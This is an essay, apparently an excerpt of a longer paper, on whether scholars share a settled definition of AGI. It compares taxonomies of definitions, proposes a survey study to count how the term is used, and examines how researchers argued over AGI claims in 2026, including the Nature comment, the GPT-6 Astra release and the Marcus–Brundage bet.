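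Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what each counts as an achievement, and adds a sixth position for people who refuse to set a threshold. If a definition counts more than one thing as an achievement, he puts it in the family of its main one and marks it as a hybrid.

| Category | Kriuk | Aguilera Briones |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Task breadth; capability ensemble | Performance superiority; capability ontology; psychometric profile |
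| Learning | Task transfer | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
| Work | None | Economic substitution |
| Other | Unifying mechanism | None |
| Rejection | None | Deflationary position |

The match is approximate, since a list of abilities doesn't have to set a human standard for each one. But the table shows that the number of families means little. Aguilera Briones separates the framework of Morris and colleagues from the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues because one ranks systems by level and the other uses psychological tests, but both compare machines with humans across a broad range of mental abilities. Breadth accounts for one of the five families if we count only his performance family, and three if we also count these two.

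Both authors also say which family is most common. Kriuk calls the any-intellectual-task definition the one "most commonly invoked in popular discussion", and Aguilera Briones writes that the performance family "dominates popular discourse". Neither gives a count. More importantly, both describe popular usage, while the reference works' claim has to be true of scholars. Specialists can use a word differently from the public, as biologists do when they call evolution a theory and don't mean that it is a guess.

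Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that companies and researchers define AGI differently. They find that companies compare AI with humans at "all tasks" (Microsoft), "most cognitive tasks" (Google) or "most economically valuable work" (OpenAI). Research definitions, in their view, repeatedly emphasize adaptation, learning, transfer and open environments. If they are right, the reference works may be reporting how companies and the public use the term.

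However, Fletcher and Vu Khan have little evidence about research definitions. They discuss only five, and four of them (Legg and Hutter's, Wang's, Xu's and Chollet's) belong to the learning tradition. The fifth is from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose opening description of AGI is nearly the same as the Google definition that Fletcher and Vu Khan count as a company definition. If they had included the definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Burnell and colleagues, the research definitions would have looked considerably more like the companies'.

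Some researchers also use the popular meaning themselves. Before sorting definitions into families, Kriuk introduces general intelligence as a machine that could in principle do "anything a competent human can do", though his preface distinguishes general systems by their ability to form their own goals. *Artificial General Intelligence vs. Industry 4.0* (Kumpulainen and Terziyan, 2022), a review of AGI research for people in manufacturing, describes AGI as a machine's ability "to perform consciously any task that a human can". This is as broad as any definition in the tables, but it also includes physical tasks and requires consciousness, so placing it in a single category would leave out part of its meaning. These two examples don't establish what most scholars mean by AGI, which a study could only find out by counting uses like these.

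### Legg and Hutter's seventy definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. One dictionary defines intelligence as the "capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", and the psychologist Edwin Boring defined it in 1923 as whatever intelligence tests measure. People sometimes cite the collection to show that nobody agrees about AGI, but these are definitions of intelligence, not AGI.

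Only one of the 71 entries in the collection mentions AGI. In it, Peter Voss defines intelligence as the skills needed to learn anything, then adds that achieving this with AGI would take a system that can acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills on its own. More than one mention of AGI would be suspicious, because the book that gave the field its name had come out only seven months before Legg and Hutter finished their collection.

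Goertzel's 2023 paper describes the collection correctly, but adds that most of the definitions are oriented toward general intelligence. In a passage about the unstable meaning of AGI, Aguilera Briones less carefully introduces the collection as a survey of "the term's usage", but then says that it contains definitions of intelligence.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that intelligence has no standard definition, but they found "strong similarities" between the definitions they had gathered and thought that many of them differed only in wording. People who cite them as evidence of disagreement draw a different conclusion than they did.

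None of the collection's 18 definitions from AI researchers uses human performance as the standard. McCarthy mentions people, but only to say that they, many animals and some machines have intelligence in varying kinds and degrees. At least six of the 18 refer to learning, adapting or improving over time. These definitions are useful background, but they define intelligence rather than AGI, so they don't show that the breadth definition of AGI has almost no support among researchers.

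### Why these counts can't measure frequency

Collections of definitions tend to give common and rare definitions about the same space, because their compilers want to show how definitions differ. Morris and colleagues chose nine "prominent examples", Calderonio makes no claim to completeness, and Aguilera Briones says that his selection isn't a systematic review. He also groups near-duplicates together, which helps in comparing ideas but removes the repetition that would be the main sign of a convention.

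Suppose that 70 of 100 papers define AGI by breadth in almost the same words, and the other 30 use 15 different definitions. A collection that listed each distinct definition once would have 16 entries, and only one of them, or 6 percent, would define AGI by breadth. The low counts for breadth are therefore equally compatible with a large majority of papers defining AGI this way and with few papers doing so.

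Collections also leave out authors who never define the term, who may be the majority. *Definitions of artificial intelligence*, a review of how scholars define AI in general, started with 347 articles and found definitions in only 21. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Paolo and others, who observe that most papers don't define "generality" even when their argument depends on it.

### A study that would decide the question

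Nobody seems to have published a systematic review of how scholars define AGI, one that searches the literature by a stated procedure and reports everything that meets its criteria. The closest reviews cover other subjects. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues reviewed 16 articles about the dangers of AGI. Kumpulainen and Terziyan mapped the topics of 92 articles from three journals and two conferences.

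Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) surveyed definitions of two related terms, "AI model" and "AI system", in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, which is a good model for a similar survey of AGI. They searched three large academic databases for papers published since 2012 that used words such as "definition" or "taxonomy" within four words of either term or a synonym. Removing duplicates and papers about particular applications left 896 records, of which 37 met their criteria. They noted whether each definition was original and traced the sources of those that weren't. Together with a separate search of more than 80 policy and standards documents, this showed that most official definitions go back to a few sources, notably publications by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, and Russell and Norvig's textbook.

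A study of AGI could copy most of this design. Tracing sources would be especially useful because it would show whether authors who define AGI by breadth are quoting researchers or encyclopedias. But the search would have to change, because looking for "definition" near the term finds papers that discuss its meaning, and their authors are the most likely to be unhappy with the usual definition. To measure how common each definition is, a study should instead take a random sample of all papers that contain "artificial general intelligence" anywhere in the text.

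Of the five publications that Kumpulainen and Terziyan used, two are the AGI community's own conference and journal, and none is in economics, law or philosophy. A better sample would draw separately from general AI research, the AGI community and each of the other fields that use the term, and would include research papers by company employees. It should also end in August 2026 or treat later papers separately, in case the public announcements of AGI in September changed how people use the term.

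LawAI's review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports that authors use "AGI", "strong AI" and "human-level AI" inconsistently and interchangeably. Sun and colleagues count 101 definitions of 69 terms in the review. The study should search only for "AGI", because the claim is about that term, but record when an author gives another term as a synonym.

The sample would need to be large. If 5 percent of papers that mention AGI define it, 1,000 papers would yield about 50 definitions. If half of those defined AGI by breadth, the true share could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower. Reducing this margin to five points would take about 400 definitions, or about 8,000 papers. Language models could do a first pass through the papers, and people could check a sample of the results.

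For each paper, two people working separately should record:

- every category that applies, so that a definition like Kumpulainen and Terziyan's can count under both breadth and consciousness
- whether the author requires "a wide range", "most", "virtually all" or "all" tasks
- whether physical tasks count, and which people the machine has to match
- whether the author is reporting a common meaning, choosing one for the paper or proposing a new one
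- which source, if any, the author cites for the definition

The fourth item matters because a proposal can be evidence that no convention exists. *Unsocial Intelligence* notes that some authors, including Morris and colleagues, say they want to create a common language for discussing AGI. They would have less reason to want this if they thought one already existed.

Papers that leave AGI undefined need a different method, such as the one used in *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on how researchers think about the self. When a paper gave no definition, the reviewers inferred its meaning from the theories it relied on, the work it discussed and what it measured. The first author coded 20 papers, and the team then spent 11 weeks comparing interpretations and revising the categories before the same author applied them to all 102. In a paper that tests systems on unfamiliar puzzles,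 AGI probably means the ability to learn, and in one that predicts unemployment, it probably means the ability to do people's jobs. Many papers would give no clue, and a study of AGI papers should report how many.

Even a perfect count of papers couldn't show whether readers understand them in the same way. To find out, the researchers could ask a random sample of authors whether each of three imaginary machines is AGI, and whether they expect most of their colleagues to agree. The first machine can do nearly all cognitive tasks but can't learn anything new. The second learns as well as a person but knows very little. The third can do almost any office job but is useless at everything else. Everyone would know exactly what each machine can do, so any disagreement would be about what "AGI" means.

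| Strength of convention | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Leading usage | More papers use breadth than any other category, by more than the margin of error |
| Majority usage | More than half of papers use breadth, even at the bottom of the margin of error |
| Settled usage | Authors who mean breadth rarely explain the term, authors who mean something else usually do, and most authors classify the imaginary machines by breadth and expect their colleagues to do the same |

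The researchers should calculate each result twice, once with every definition in the breadth category and once with only those that require "virtually all" or "all" cognitive tasks. In the table of 19, the stricter rule would leave only Suleyman and Bhaskar.

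## How researchers used the term when AGI was declared in 2026

If the meaning of AGI were settled, researchers who heard that AGI had arrived would take the definition for granted and argue about whether the machine met it. They had two opportunities to do so in 2026, after a comment appeared in Nature in February and after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

### The claim in Nature

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks (two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist) argue in their comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. They start from a definition they call common and informal, which describes a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Two readers quoted this definition when philosophers and others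 debated the argument under the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

This is the reference works' definition with "almost all" in place of "virtually all". The four had good reason to pick a definition their opponents would accept, because an argument that AGI exists won't persuade anyone who means something else by AGI. Their conclusion would have been much easier to defend with "a wide range of cognitive tasks". Their choice is therefore modest evidence that scholars in several fields expect AGI to mean breadth of ability. Daniel Story, one of the readers, also called the definition "standard" in passing, before he criticized how the comment uses it.

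Chen calls it a misconception that AGI must solve every problem, because "no individual human can do that". According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, he and his three co-authors understand breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth as strong performance within those domains. They look for three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They think leading models had reached the first two levels by early 2026.

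These levels don't measure what the definition requires. Suppose there are 10,000 human cognitive tasks, counting every trade, science and language, and a well-educated person can do 1,000 of them. Doing "almost all" of them would mean doing perhaps 9,500, so nobody who has ever lived would meet the definition on this reading. Chen avoids the problem by asking whether models display "the flexible, general competence characteristic of human thought". That seems a sensible standard, but a machine could meet it with 1,000 tasks. The comment thus starts with a strict definition of breadth, but its conclusion is about a looser one, closer to the "wide range" in Wikipedia's 2024 definition.

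The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to another change of wording, from "general intelligence" to "AGI", because people often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. Someone who uses it that way could accept all the evidence in the comment and still reject the conclusion.

### The replies

Nature later published a short reply by the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and his co-authors of "redefining what AGI has historically meant". They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments and tasks, with an emphasis on adapting to what is new. In their account, this meaning remained "broadly stable for many years" until others weakened it.

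Two groups of scholars writing in the same journal each appealed to an established meaning of AGI, but they named different meanings. That would be very odd if either meaning were settled, but less odd if one were merely the most common.

The reply's history is questionable. It relies on Legg and Hutter, who were defining intelligence rather than AGI, and on Goertzel's 2014 survey, which Morris and colleagues cite for a breadth definition. It also cites Hendrycks and colleagues for the importance of reliable generalization. But they give a machine the "gauntlet of cognitive batteries used to test people", while according to the reply, AGI was never about success on "fixed or curated task batteries".

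Much of the reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues doesn't depend on what AGI means. They argue that companies train models on benchmarks, or on very similar data, so scores overstate what the models can do elsewhere. Someone who defined AGI by breadth could make the same argument. They also play down AI proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, describing them as mainly a rapid search through existing techniques. The AGI Society reports that in September OpenAI announced a much more ambitious result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem proposed by one of its models. The problem is a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Such results can change people's minds about what machines can do, but they don't affect what AGI meant in 2007.

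The other published reply, Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026), doesn't discuss definitions. Vannacci argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for people's cognitive behaviour, whereas the known mechanism of language models, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, is enough to explain what they do. He thinks that to establish AGI, we would need evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour.

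Vannacci presents this as a point about evidence, but it also affects what the term means. A machine that did every cognitive task as well as any human, and whose engineers could explain each step, would be AGI under every breadth definition but could never pass his test. He seems to reserve the term for something like real understanding. The philosopher Tim Maudlin takes a similar view in the Daily Nous discussion, where he uses the example of a giant look-up table to argue that the comment's definition "fails immediately". Maudlin thinks the definition is a bad one, but he doesn't deny that people use it.

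### The statements about Astra

Greg Brockman was more cautious about declaring AGI than the headlines suggested. At the launch briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He had not given one, which left them little basis for deciding.

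In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI. He said that "it hasn't played out like that at all" and that people have their own definitions. When the interviewer suggested that AGI had some connection to continuous learning, Brockman answered that the real question was whether a system could learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, regardless of whether it kept its memories in its network or in written notes. His answer is much closer to a definition based on learning than to the one in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work.

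Jensen Huang's post of 6 September read, in full, "AGI has arrived". Huang had an obvious interest in the announcement, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's processors (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already declared AGI earlier in the year, citing the popularity of AI agents. If he was right the first time, AGI arrived before Astra's release.

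Executives' statements are weak evidence of scholarly usage, but researchers' reactions to them are more useful. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. His complaint may suggest that AGI has no settled definition, since nobody would complain about a missing definition of "prime". But he may only have wanted Huang to commit to a threshold, which people can reasonably demand even for a word with a clear meaning. We know what a "long-lasting" battery is, for example, but still want to hear how many hours it lasts.

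### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which grew out of the community that made the term popular, published its report on 10 September. The Society compared Astra with the tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed over the years, rather than with a single definition of AGI, because, it said, none of the tests is generally accepted.

Those tests have very little in common. They include:

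- Turing's imitation game, about conversation
- the Lovelace Test, which asks for creations that a system's designers can't account for through its design, a demand rather like Vannacci's
- Nilsson's employment test and the coffee test
- a test of adaptation in computer-generated environments that adjusts to the speed and level of the system
- the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues
- measures of how long a task an AI system can complete on its own
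- work on Atari games, robots and the crash rates of driverless cars

A crash rate is relevant if AGI has to do physical tasks, but hardly matters if AGI is about thinking. Because the Society didn't start from a definition, it had no basis for leaving such tests out. But it may have wanted a neutral survey, much as Goertzel wanted the community's conferences to be neutral about methods.

Its evidence about Astra is uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on a test of using a computer, but only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Some of the older tests had no result for Astra, and the entry for the imitation game refers to evidence from earlier GPT models.

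The Society also raises the question of what counts as one system. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. Crediting "OpenAI's AI" with both achievements attributes to it a broader range of abilities than either model has shown. Most breadth definitions refer to "a system" or "a machine" without specifying whether several models can count as one, although this could decide whether a company has reached "virtually all" tasks.

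### Ten tasks and a bet

The Society included one list because Marcus had referred to it when he answered Huang. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks as the terms of a bet. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wagered $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, with the money going to charity. The tasks, slightly shortened, are:

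1. follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its characters and plot
2. do the same for a new novel, going beyond the literal text
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
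7. write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays
9. make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
10. convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check

For tasks 7 to 9, the AI must work with little or no human involvement. The AI can't be ten separate systems, but its makers can tailor it somewhat to each task, using perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in hardware. A panel of judges will decide the result.

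Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes out of ten would be "strong evidence" for the G in AGI. Almost no human would reach that score. They describe four of the tasks as what one might expect of ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability and four as ones that "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". A machine that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would score only six, so to reach eight it would also need two of the hardest four, which appear to be the last four on the list. If one of those were checking proofs, the other would have to be writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay or making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

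Forrester, a research and advisory firm, complains that several of these tasks seem to require superintelligence rather than AGI. It also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped develop the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published. The complaint about difficulty is fair, since Marcus and Brundage say they drew on earlier lists of criteria both for AGI and for "intelligence on par with leading humans". But the accusation gets the order wrong, because the bet was made ten months before the definition was published.

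The two standards differ a great deal. A machine could score 100 percent on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues without being able to write a prize-winning screenplay. Marcus can consistently support both standards if he regards the ten tasks as evidence of AGI rather than as its definition. But when he said in September that AGI hadn't arrived, listeners couldn't have known which standard he was using.

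### The standards that researchers applied

Two magazines asked researchers. Musser spoke to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argues that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He thinks that predicting the next word well requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that can do it can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. He therefore considers the first large language models general, although they were barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig had made the same claim in 2023 in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, where they compared such models with ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1945, which was already general-purpose although later computers were enormously faster.

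Joscha Bach, another pioneer of AGI research, disagrees. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason much better. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark and that current models can't go on learning as people do. Under a breadth definition, the test would instead be whether Astra could do every cognitive task that Goertzel can.

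In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would be amazed if Astra had "matched all human cognitive capabilities". He expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney denied that Astra had achieved AGI, on the grounds that there was "no sufficiently stable definition" to judge it by. She asked which humans a machine had to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. Her reason supports suspending judgement more than it supports saying no, since without a stable definition nobody can tell whether Astra is AGI.

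The table sorts these standards with the categories used for the published collections of definitions.

| Who | Standard applied | Type | Has AGI arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and co-authors | Almost all cognitive tasks, later flexible general competence | Breadth | Yes, before Astra |
| Walsh | All human cognitive capabilities | Breadth | Very doubtful |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten varied tasks, as evidence | Breadth | Bet runs to the end of 2027 |
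| Bach | Learning and reasoning well from little data | Learning | No |
| Goertzel | Creativity and continued learning | Learning | No |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Flexibility and transfer to new situations | Learning | No, before Astra |
| Vannacci | Behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain | Consciousness or understanding | Not established |
| Agüera y Arcas | Open-ended ability through language | Other | Yes, with the first large language models |
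| Rebecca Johnson | No definition stable enough to apply | Rejection | Not on the public evidence |

Some of these placements are debatable. We could classify Goertzel's demand for creativity under breadth, because creative work is a cognitive task. Johnson rejects the existing definitions more clearly than she rejects the idea of general intelligence. No type has a majority, however we settle these cases.

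### Disagreement about the machine and about the word

A defender of the convention can reply that researchers who disagree about whether a machine is AGI may still mean the same thing by the term, just as jurors can agree on what "murder" means and disagree about whether the defendant did it. But if the researchers would still disagree even if they all knew everything the machine can and can't do, at least part of their disagreement is about what "AGI" means.

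Marcus and Brundage are the clearest case of disagreement about the machine. They accept the same ten tasks and disagree only about what will happen, so they were able to bet. Even people who agree on what a hot summer is would name a temperature before betting on one, so the fact that Marcus and Brundage first had to write out ten tasks and appoint judges doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed about the term.

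Chen and Walsh are harder to classify. Both speak of human cognitive abilities in general, and much of their disagreement is factual. But suppose Astra could do nearly everything, yet failed at a dozen trivial things any eight-year-old can manage. Walsh's "all" would rule it out, while Chen and his co-authors would presumably not change their view, since they say that any exact threshold is arbitrary. A vague term would produce this kind of disagreement even among people who agreed on its meaning. Their uses of the term are therefore compatible with a convention that defines AGI by breadth, but not with one that fixes the share of tasks required.

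Chen and Bach disagree about what the term means. Neither denies that language models need far more data than children do. The Nature comment, in a passage quoted by a Daily Nous reader, dismisses this as irrelevant, because a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays no worse than one who needed a single year. Bach thinks the amount a system has to read is central to whether it is intelligent. They agree about the relevant facts, and more facts of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement. The same is true of Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel. Agüera y Arcas was willing to call the weak chatbots of a few years ago AGI, while Goertzel doesn't use the term even for a system that speeds up his own work.

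So the reply explains some of the dispute, but not most of it. The dispute may also overstate how much researchers disagreed, because journalists look for people who disagree and journal editors choose replies that object to something. Bach and Goertzel also come from a community where definitions based on learning have always been popular. Most AI researchers, if asked, might have answered as Walsh did. His answer is the best evidence for the convention in this episode, because he moved from "AGI" to "all human cognitive capabilities" without explaining the step, as people do when they take a meaning for granted.

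Most researchers in this dispute treated other standards for AGI as mistaken opinions about intelligence or as bad definitions, not as misuses of the term. By contrast, anyone who counted 1 as a prime would soon be corrected on what the word means. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are the main exception. They accused others of changing the meaning of AGI, and the people they accused had started from the breadth definition.
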